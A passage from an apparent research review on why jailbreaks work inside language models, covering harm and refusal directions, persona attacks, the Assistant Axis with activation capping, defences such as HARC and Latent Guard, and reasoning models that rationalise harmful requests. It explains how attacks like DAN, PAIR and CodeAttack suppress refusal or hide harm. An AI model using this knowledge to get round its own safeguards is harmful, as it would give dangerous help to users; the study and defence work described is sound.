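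That last outcome is weak evidence by itself, because a direction with no effect would also produce it. The harmful case is more informative. When asked about making a bomb, the model answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

A reader of the researchers' online post objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a model that was truly refusing would decline to answer it. The reader argued that if steering with the refusal direction produces "No", the direction may not control refusal at all. The researchers replied that the direction mostly carries a signal to write the words models use when they refuse, and that its name only describes this function. They accepted that this may be shallower than a decision to decline.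 They also expected that if the prompt did not prescribe the two answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

The objection does not challenge the harmfulness direction, but it changes what "blocking the refusal" means. An attack may only need to make a few stock phrases less likely, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mainly on the first tokens of a response.

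Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do, so different kinds of harm may trigger refusal through a shared mechanism. Because harmfulness directions vary, a single one averaged over many categories may represent some of them poorly. A low reading on it could mean that an attack has hidden the harm, or that the direction doesn't capture that kind of harm well.

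### Harm that stays visible under a jailbreak

The requests in the clustering study contained no jailbreaks. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same measurements to jailbreak prompts, the states at the template token were mostly on the side of requests the model answers. At the last instruction token, the states for some kinds of jailbreak were still clearly on the harmful side. For these attacks, at least, the model seems to have represented the harm but failed to refuse.

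The researchers used this to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its state at the last instruction token is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On persuasive rewordings that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that models had wrongly refused, so it was not just labelling everything as harmful.

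The 75% figure makes it harder to match each attack family to a single route. For about three quarters of the persuasion prompts, Qwen2 represented the request as harmful and answered it anyway, even though persuasion rewrites requests to look legitimate and so should be good at hiding harm. The detector classified the other quarter as harmless. Persuasion may therefore block refusal for some requests and hide the harm in others.

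Fine-tuning gives further evidence that a model can represent harm without refusing, although it changes the model's weights, which a prompt cannot do. After the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, the internal harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged.

### Three attacks with different signatures

Chua and colleagues compared how three attacks affect the two signals. They computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles by layer 27, where the researchers made their main comparison.

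They chose DAN to represent persona attacks, PAIR to represent rewording and CodeAttack to represent attacks that disguise a request, in this case as a programming task. Each had a different effect on the two signals:

| | Refusal signal active | Refusal signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmfulness signal active** | Plain harmful requests | DAN |
| **Harmfulness signal suppressed** | PAIR | CodeAttack, harmless requests |

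Two of the attacks fit the account well. DAN leaves the harm visible but blocks the refusal, as one would expect if the model's objectives conflicted. CodeAttack makes a harmful request look much like a harmless one, which is consistent with safety training that had not covered requests written as code. However, the comparison includes only one attack from each family, and DAN's effect could come from its demand that the response open in a particular way rather than from the persona.

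PAIR is harder to explain because the refusal signal was active and the model still gave a harmful answer. If PAIR worked by hiding the harm, the refusal signal should have fallen too, as it did with CodeAttack. The active refusal signal is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's main claims, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. It also conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues, who found in other models that PAIR moved the internal state away from refusal, and that undoing this change made the attack fail.

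Refusal may not require both a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding only a refusal direction, although they may have added more of it than a prompt normally produces. A direct test would be to restore the harmfulness signal in successful PAIR prompts and see whether the model refuses.

The low harmfulness reading for PAIR may also be partly an artefact. It was below the reading for harmless requests at nearly every layer, and was among its lowest in the first few layers. States that early have had little processing beyond the token itself, so some of the difference may come from wording or from how the prompts end. Chua and colleagues suggest instead that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-conscious text. The Latent Guard result gives some reason to doubt this, since most persuasive rewordings still looked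 harmful inside Qwen2.

The signatures were less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B, the second model in the study. DAN and PAIR prompts both had moderate to high readings for harm and refusal at the layer the researchers plotted, although PAIR's average harmfulness reading, taken layer by layer, was again negative. CodeAttack prompts looked harmless in both models. This finding is the most consistent of the three and the best evidence that an attack can hide harm.

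### Attacks that strengthen agreement

An attack could leave the refusal signal intact and still succeed by strengthening something that competes with refusal. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report evidence of this in *JailbreakScope*, although they describe their results differently. They studied seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models, and calculated how strongly each attention head's output favours a refusal word such as "Sorry" over an agreeable word such as "Sure".

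In Llama-2-7B, one attention head stood out for promoting refusal of harmful requests, and another for promoting agreement to harmless ones. The researchers scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its normal level for that kind of request.

| Prompt to Llama-2-7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
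| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (code framing) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| PAIR (rewording) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The results in He et al. do not support the paper's conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal component and strengthens the agreement component. PAIR and GCG left the refusal head at full strength and also activated the agreement head. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz weakened the refusal head but barely affected the agreement head. DeepInception changed both heads so much that their activity was close to that for harmless requests.

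The PAIR figures are consistent with the active refusal signal that Chua and colleagues found, and they suggest that agreement can outweigh that signal. An explanation based only on harm and refusal signals leaves out this possibility.

The GCG result conflicts with the single-suffix study by Arditi and colleagues, in which the heads that normally produced the refusal signal contributed much less. Arditi and colleagues examined eight heads in a different model, and the one head that He and colleagues followed may not represent the rest. The results also vary by model, since ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon weakened the refusal head considerably in Llama-2-7B but left it at full strength in Vicuna-7B. The scores measure only a head's direct contribution to two words, so they don't show whether restoring the head to its normal activity would stop the attack.

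He and colleagues also trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classed DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe at every layer. They classed PAIR and AutoDAN prompts as safe in early layers but harmful by the last ones. The researchers take a "safe" result to mean that the attack has deceived the model about harm. But the probes read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal of refusal rather than harm. When He and colleagues translated two of the probes' directions into words, the words on the harmful side included "Sorry" and "cannot". The probes may therefore have measured whether the model was about to refuse.

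Across the five models, the correlation between the probes' readings and the heads' activity ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. Some of this correlation is built in, because the researchers used the probes' directions to choose the refusal and agreement words. An earlier version of the study, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), said that analyzing the components uncovers the causes of the deception. The published version is more cautious and warns that an accurate probe does not show that the model relies on what the probe detects.

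He and colleagues followed the model past its first token, which produced the study's most useful result for the PAIR puzzle. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave concrete, usable help, and some successful answers began with a refusal. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few tokens, while the model apologised. The activity then faded and the model complied. In a PAIR example, refusal words remained the most likely next words from the middle layers to the last.

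A refusal signal that is active before the answer may therefore be genuine and still not prevent a harmful answer later. Whether this explains the PAIR result in Llama-3.1-8B depends on how often those answers also began with a refusal.

### Recognising harm while writing the answer

If a model can change course during its answer, the signals there matter too. Chua and colleagues computed a second pair of directions from the model's states averaged over the first 32 tokens of its answers:

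harm direction = mean over harmful answers − mean over harmless answers

refusal direction = mean over refusals − mean over harmful answers

They then scaled each vector to length 1. A safety-trained model rarely gives harmful answers to plain requests, so they ablated the usual refusal direction to get them. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction from the prompt was similar to the one from the answer. The two refusal directions were also similar to each other, and the harm directions were nearly at right angles to the refusal directions.

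Both signals were strong during answers to DAN and PAIR prompts, close to their levels for plain harmful requests. The harm that PAIR had apparently hidden in the prompt was detectable during the answer. The signals were weaker during CodeAttack answers but still differed from those during harmless ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content as it writes it, even when it did not detect harm in the request.

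A code-framed request disguises the harm, but the answer may state it more openly, and the model processes its own answer like any other text. The harm direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless text, so it may detect harmful writing without representing anything about the model's own conduct. The main comparison also used the token with the strongest reading for each type of prompt, so it shows the signal's peak rather than its usual level.

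The refusal signal is the more surprising result because it was strong while the model was complying. The researchers explain that the signal comes too late, after the opening of the answer has committed the model to continuing. This fits what Qi and colleagues found about opening tokens. The result also means that a high reading on this direction does not by itself make a model refuse, which is a reason to be cautious about the readings taken from the prompt.

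### Training on both signals

Chua and colleagues built a defence on their account, called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). It fine-tunes a model so that harmful prompts activate both signals. Let h be the cosine similarity between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and f the similarity between the state at the post-instruction position and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

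max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − f)

Suppose a prompt has h = 0.6 and f = 0.1, as a DAN prompt might. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training pushes the refusal signal up until f reaches 0.5. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is max(0, h) + max(0, f), which pushes both signals down to zero or below. The same penalties apply to the directions in the answer. The researchers call this coupling, but no term in the formula links h to f, so any link must form because training raises or lowers both on the same prompts.

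The training loss has two other terms, one that teaches the model to write refusals to harmful requests and a KL penalty that discourages changes in its predictions on harmless ones.

The researchers tested the result with PAIR, CodeAttack, DeepInception and PAP, which rewords requests persuasively. The average score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B (a 4.67-fold drop) and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen-2.5-7B (4.75-fold). The paper calls these scores attack success rates, but its appendix defines them as rescaled average ratings. A judge model rates each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.430 therefore means an average rating of 2.72, and 0.092 means 1.37. Many half-harmful answers could produce the same score as a few fully harmful ones.

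The training also combines several changes, so not all of the drop is evidence for the two-signal account. The researchers trained versions with some parts left out, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B separate the contributions. The last row gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused, which measures over-caution.

| | Original model | Refusal text only | Refusal text and KL penalty | Full HARC |
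|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.180 | 0.060 |
| PAP | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.130 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.390 | 0.290 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.109 | 0.239 | 0.065 | 0.035 |

Training on refusal text alone protected the model from PAIR slightly better than HARC did, but it made the model refuse far more harmless requests. The last two columns differ only in the penalties on the two signals, so comparing them is the fairest test of those penalties. Adding the penalties cut the average over the three attacks from 0.233 to 0.120 in Llama and from 0.400 to 0.173 in Qwen. Strengthening the two signals therefore seems to help a good deal, but it cuts the average by about half, not by a factor of four or five.

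The training helped least against CodeAttack, whose score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. This is expected under this account, because training has little to strengthen when an attack activates neither signal. In the model's internal representations, DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards plain harmful requests after training, while CodeAttack prompts stayed among the harmless ones.

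A more specific prediction held in Llama but not in Qwen. If the harm in CodeAttack becomes visible only in the answer, training on signals in the answer should work better against it than training on signals in the prompt. In Llama, training on the answer scored 0.220 and training on the prompt scored 0.270, where lower is better. In Qwen, the scores were 0.330 and 0.270. These figures come from single training runs, so neither difference is very reliable.

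Anyone who can change the model's weights can also easily remove HARC's protection, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC.

### Reasoning models that recognise harm and still comply

Reasoning models offer another way to examine the gap between recognising harm and refusing, because they often write down that a request is harmful before they answer it. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that developers had trained further on mathematics or code, with no intention of making them less safe. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plain harmful requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%.

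No user was trying to jailbreak these models, but in 20% to 60% of their harmful answers, the models gave an excuse for the request in their own reasoning, for example that the user might be a security professional or might be writing fiction. In over 85% of such cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

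Internal measurements suggest that the model's excuses lower perceived harmfulness as well as raise compliance, so this case is less clearly one of visible harm and blocked refusal than it looks. Yong and Bach computed one direction for perceived harmfulness and another for compliance, and tracked both through the reasoning of the model s1.1-7B. In 102 cases where the model had written an excuse, the sentence containing it on average lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9 on their scale and raised compliance by 3.1. When they had the model rewrite that sentence without an excuse, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged, the changes were only 0.1 and −0.2.

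The model therefore represented the harm at first, and its own reasoning then weakened that representation. In the two-signal account, this counts as partly hiding the harm. A measurement at a single token would have shown only one of these stages.

After the excuse lowered perceived harmfulness, steering it back up restored refusals, and larger increases restored more. The rewritten sentences are better evidence than this steering because they change the cause and leave the rest of the reasoning alone.

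Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found the loss of refusal at a different point. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, such as versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high through most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which form the template that closes the reasoning before the answer. Safer reasoning models showed little or no drop.

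The researchers describe the high stretch as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the refusals they used to train the probe were all responses to harmful requests, while the other examples came from ordinary conversations, so the probe could have learned to detect harm instead. If so, the model still represents the harm while it reasons, but this fails to lead to a refusal at the template.

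Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, from about 32% on one set of plain requests. This is stronger evidence than the head scores in JailbreakScope, because the researchers changed the heads and observed the effect on behaviour. The rate could also fall because the model had started refusing too much, so the result would be most convincing alongside evidence that the model still behaved normally on harmless requests.

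The two studies need not conflict, since they measured different signals and most reasoning models may fail in more than one way. Yong and Bach note that their mechanism explains only some of the harmful answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating refusal directions made reasoning models comply more often, but the method worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and somewhat reduced general ability. This fits their finding that whether a model complies is partly determined during its reasoning.

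## The view that persona attacks change which character the model plays

The persona account explains jailbreaks by the character the model is playing, rather than by its signals of harm and refusal, as the earlier accounts do. A model can play many characters besides the assistant its developers trained it to be, and most of them have no particular reason to refuse. If a prompt makes the model answer as one of them, the model may give harmful help because that character would.

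This account applies mainly to persona and role-play attacks. It depends on two claims: that a model represents how far it has moved from its usual character, and that moving it back prevents the harmful answer.

### One character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the general idea, which they don't claim is original. To predict the next words of a novel or a forum thread, a model has to anticipate what the people in it would say. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate a huge range of people and fictional characters. Post-training, which includes safety training, refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Users normally talk to the Assistant, but the model can still imitate the others.

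Marks and colleagues use the idea to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code have produced text expressing a wish to harm people. A person who slips vulnerabilities into someone's code is more likely to be malicious, so this training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. A persona jailbreak could have a similar effect during a conversation by describing a different character in the prompt.

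Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully the idea explains the behaviour of AI assistants. The idea is also loose enough to fit many results after the fact, so the case that it explains jailbreaks depends on measurements inside the model.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

The most direct measurements come from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts with another model's help and combined each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then marked whether each answer took on the role fully, partly or not at all.

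The researchers discarded answers in which the model did not take on the role. To get a role vector, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, keeping full and partial role-play separate. They computed a vector for the default Assistant in the same way, from answers to the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none.

These role vectors come from the answer, whereas most of the harm and refusal directions in earlier sections come from the end of the prompt. A role vector therefore describes how the model writes once it has started answering and does not directly measure a decision to refuse.

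Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fanciful characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end of this direction but nearer the middle of the next nine. The analysis used only the role vectors, so the method did not force the Assistant to an extreme.

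They defined the Assistant Axis with a difference of means:

v = mean state of the default Assistant − mean of the fully role-playing role vectors

At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading direction in each model. Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers added the axis to base models, the models more often said they had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant.

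Steering a chat model along the axis affects which character it adopts. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, so the far end of the axis does not correspond to a villain or any other clear character.

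The axis may also measure something broader than character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that shift a model between answering as the Assistant and narrating a story. Steering with these features moved the model along a similar axis between the Assistant and role-played personas. Playing a character may therefore rely partly on the same mechanisms as writing fiction.

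### Steering under persona jailbreaks

To test the axis on jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues took 1,100 prompts from an existing collection that covers 44 categories of harm. Each prompt cast the model as a harmful character and then asked a question related to that character's activities. The three models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the questions without the persona.

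Fewer refusals cannot explain all of this difference, because some of the questions are harmless by themselves. In one example, the persona is a business owner known for evading tax, and the question is how to reduce overhead costs. Without the persona, a model would have no reason to refuse the question or to mention tax evasion. The persona supplies part of the harmful request as well as a character to answer it.

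Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For instance, when Qwen was playing a hacker and was asked about avoiding detection in unsecured systems, the steered model recommended encryption and multi-factor authentication, as if the user wanted to protect a system.

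This result is hard to explain as a restored refusal signal, which should have produced refusals. It would be expected if the model had returned to answering as the Assistant. But steering may only have made the model ignore its role instructions and answer the question as written. That would be enough to produce a harmless answer when the question is harmless without the persona, and the result would then be little evidence of how a persona overcomes the refusal of an openly harmful request.

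In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) later combined AIM, a well-known persona jailbreak, with 315 requests that are unsafe by themselves, and translated both into nine languages. Qwen3-32B gave clear and useful harmful help 51.1% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant cut this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. So the axis also has an effect when the requests are unsafe without a persona, although this evidence comes from one jailbreak and one model.

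### Activation capping

Steering changes every answer, including those that were never at risk, and can make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes a state only when its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual-stream state, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. Despite the name, this version sets a minimum. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ. Otherwise, the "min" term is 0 and the state stays the same.

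Suppose v = (0.8, 0.6) and τ = 7. A state of (8, 4) has a projection of 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.8, so capping doesn't change it. A state of (1, 2) has a projection of 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, which is 5 below τ. The formula adds 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) and produces (5, 5), whose projection is exactly 7. The component perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

Capping only returns one component to a normal level, as Yu and colleagues' reset did with the refusal component. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which they report is close to the average for the default Assistant.

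Capping a single layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the network. The best settings reduced harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. A summary by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, puts the reduction at roughly 50%. These settings did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

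These percentages are relative to the original rate, so a 60% reduction would lower a jailbreak success rate of 65.3% to about 26%, and one of 88.5% to about 35%. The researchers also chose the settings from many alternatives based on scores on the same kinds of test, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts. Still, intervening on one direction stopped more than half of the harmful answers with no visible damage, which is good evidence that the axis matters for these attacks. Some attacks may have survived because the cap was too weak, or because personas also work in ways the axis does not capture.

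One case study shows how position on the axis and refusal can change together. The researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its projection started far from the Assistant, and the model consistently gave unethical information. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the runs.

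The intervening questions didn't tell the model to refuse, but they put more text between the persona instruction and the harmful request, and that request was new. The example therefore illustrates the account but doesn't test it. In a separate analysis of many conversations, the latest user message predicted well where the next answer would lie on the axis, so a few ordinary questions could plausibly move the model back toward the Assistant. With capping, Qwen still accepted the broker role but refused the harmful requests or redirected them to ethical alternatives.

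Capping also depends on language, which the original study could not show because it used English. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The model's default state in each of the 30 other languages lay below the threshold set for English, so the English cap would alter even ordinary answers in those languages.

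### Why distance from the Assistant is not enough

If persona attacks work by moving a model away from the Assistant, its distance from the Assistant should predict how often it later gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions. The researchers followed each of the 2,750 resulting openings with 440 harmful questions, one per conversation, and compared the share of harmful answers with the model's position on the axis in the first turn.

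The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, and answers tended to be more harmful when the model's position was further from the Assistant. The researchers measured this position before the model received the harmful question, so it could not simply reflect the harmful content of the answer, as measurements taken while the model is already complying can.

Squaring this correlation shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. For example, the angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. However, openings that stayed close to the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers.

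Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but doesn't determine which traits the model adopts. This also helps explain why steering away from the Assistant raised the success of persona jailbreaks only slightly, since the prompts had already supplied a harmful character. A character's effect may also depend on the model and the attack, as *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that the same persona trait could affect susceptibility to jailbreaks very differently across both.

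### A feature for toxic characters

A second internal measure may capture some of the difference between a benevolent character and a malicious one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) investigates why fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrowly bad data, such as incorrect car-repair advice, made it malicious in general. The researchers worked at OpenAI and had access to the model's internal states.

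They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model and compared how active each feature was before and after the bad fine-tuning. On that basis, they chose the 1,000 features they judged most promising and steered with them. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in ordinary text mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the badly fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious behaviour.

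They noticed that the feature was also active on jailbreaks, so they measured its peak activity on 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and 15,000 ordinary instructions. They used another model to identify the jailbreaks that described a persona in detail. The feature was most active on these detailed persona jailbreaks, less active on other jailbreaks and barely active on ordinary instructions.

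The researchers summarised the separation with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the comparison group. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three persona jailbreaks have peak activities of 9, 7 and 4, and two comparison prompts have 5 and 1. The persona jailbreak scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 4 against 5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

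The toxic persona feature separated persona attacks from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93. The second result matters more for the persona account, because any feature that responds to offensive or suspicious text could separate jailbreaks from ordinary instructions. This result, from a closed model, is some of the clearest evidence that persona prompts produce a distinctive internal state.

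The result is limited evidence about how jailbreaks succeed. The model that sorted the prompts counted only personas that were "atypical and transgressive", so the feature may partly detect transgressive language. The feature was also highly active on passages that users had flagged as offensive, which need not involve a persona. And the comparison included prompts regardless of whether the attacks worked. Showing that the feature helps a jailbreak succeed would require suppressing it during successful persona attacks and checking whether the harmful answers stop. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of suppression worked in fine-tuned models, but there a change in the weights had caused the harmful answers.

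Another link between the two phenomena appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for incorrect advice. The models sometimes named an alternative persona, such as DAN, in their chains of thought.

### Characters learned through fine-tuning

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that emergent misalignment and persona jailbreaks both activate a character the model has already learned. They fine-tuned two open models on everyday questions answered in the style of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. They then tried persona-aligned jailbreaks, which frame a harmful request to suit the character. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer gave help that someone could act on.

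| Success of persona-aligned jailbreaks | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 81% | 45% | 81% |

Fine-tuning on the evil character hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU, so the harmful answers did not come from general damage. But the table also shows that the same prompts almost never worked on the original models. The prompts alone did not bring out any evil character those models may have contained, so the fine-tuning had to create one or make it much easier to reach. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary jailbreaks, in which the attacker can only write prompts.

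Fine-tuning may also have weakened refusal in general, whatever character it taught. Another experiment in the study partly addresses this by training models to show a harmful character only when a trigger phrase appeared before the request. Without the trigger, the models still refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. With it, persona-aligned jailbreaks for the evil character succeeded 89% of the time in Llama and 95% in Qwen. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a model can evidently contain a harmful character even when its refusals look intact. The experiment doesn't show whether normal training leaves such characters for a prompt to bring out.

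Su and colleagues also measured how far Qwen's answers moved along an "evil" direction. Answers to successful persona-aligned jailbreaks moved far along it, while answers to direct requests that had failed stayed near the baseline. The two groups differ both in how the request was framed and in whether the model complied, and a harmful answer may score as evil because of what it contains. It would be more informative to compare successful and failed attempts that share the same framing, measuring them before the answer begins. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

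### Attacks without a persona

The main gap in the case for a separate persona mechanism is that interventions on the Assistant Axis were tested only on persona attacks. Lu and colleagues took all their jailbreaks from a persona collection, and Yoo and colleagues chose AIM because it tells the model to play a harmful character. Neither group tested steering or capping on optimised suffixes, ciphers or rewordings, so their results do not rule out that these attacks also shift the model along the axis. If capping stopped GCG suffixes just as well, the axis would look more like a general safety signal than a measure of character.

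Two findings suggest that the boundary between persona attacks and other jailbreaks may not be sharp. Other jailbreaks also activated OpenAI's toxic persona feature to some extent, though less than persona jailbreaks did. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default state lay further from the Assistant end of the English axis in languages with less text on the web, where harmful requests also succeed more often. Translating a request into one of these languages might therefore move a model in the same direction as a persona does, without asking it to play a character. However, the English axis matches those languages' own axes less well, and that alone could make the default state appear further from the Assistant end.

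Persona prompts usually contain more than a persona. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), adding only a persona to a plain request raised harmful compliance by an average of 3.7 percentage points, far less than a full role-play prompt did. A change of character could also work through the refusal signal instead of bypassing it. Chua and colleagues found that DAN left the harm visible but suppressed refusal, as one would expect if the model had adopted a character that recognises harm and does not object to it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the axis and the refusal direction during the same attacks, then restore each one while keeping the other as the attack left it.

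## The view that mechanisms differ by attack, model and request

Each account so far explains only some jailbreaks well. For example, PAIR succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B while the refusal signal was active, and no one has tested steering along the Assistant Axis on attacks without a persona. Some researchers take such gaps as a sign that no short list of mechanisms will explain every jailbreak. They think the reason a jailbreak works depends on the attack, the model and the request together, and that an explanation averaged over many prompts can miss what happened in any one of them.

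If this view is right, the internal states that predict success for one attack should predict it poorly for another. The changes needed to undo a successful jailbreak should also vary from case to case.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested the first prediction in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), later published at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, in November 2025. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which makes 10,500 prompts. They report 10,800 jailbreak attempts, so the total presumably includes the 300 plain requests. They ran the prompts on five open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and a grader model judged the answers. Most attacks rarely worked, with a median success rate between 2% and 10% in four of the models and 26% in Ministral-8B.

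Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an attack would work, whereas most of the probes described earlier detect harm or refusal. Each probe's input was the model's state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. The researchers used equal numbers of successful and failed attacks, so guessing would be right half the time.

The study compared linear and non-linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a fixed weight and adds the results, so it can separate two groups only with a flat boundary. The main non-linear probe first passes the state through a small network of eight units, so the effect of one number can depend on another.

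Suppose a state has two numbers, and a jailbreak succeeds when exactly one of them is high. The successes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the failures are (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups. They also have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero and would reveal nothing. But a small network can compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

which is 1 for both successes and 0 for both failures.

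The probes were over 80% accurate in both Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% accurate in Qwen and Gemma, on attacks they had seen in training. The prompt's representation therefore contains information that helps predict whether an attack will succeed before the model starts its response. Linear probes did nearly as well as non-linear ones.

Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested the probes on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Mean accuracy on the unfamiliar attack was typically under 70% and often worse than guessing. Only a few probes scored above 80%. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the model's representations.

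The drop could have other causes. A probe can do well on familiar attacks partly by detecting which attack a prompt uses, because some attacks succeed far more often than others. This doesn't help with a new attack, even one that works in the same way. A new attack might also shift all its states to one side of the probe's boundary, so that the probe puts successes and failures in the same class, although the successes might still lie further along the probe's direction. Testing how well a probe ranks successes above failures within each attack would help distinguish these causes from a real difference in mechanism.

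Some of the tests also had little data. Even the best attack on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded only about 42 times out of 300 (14%).

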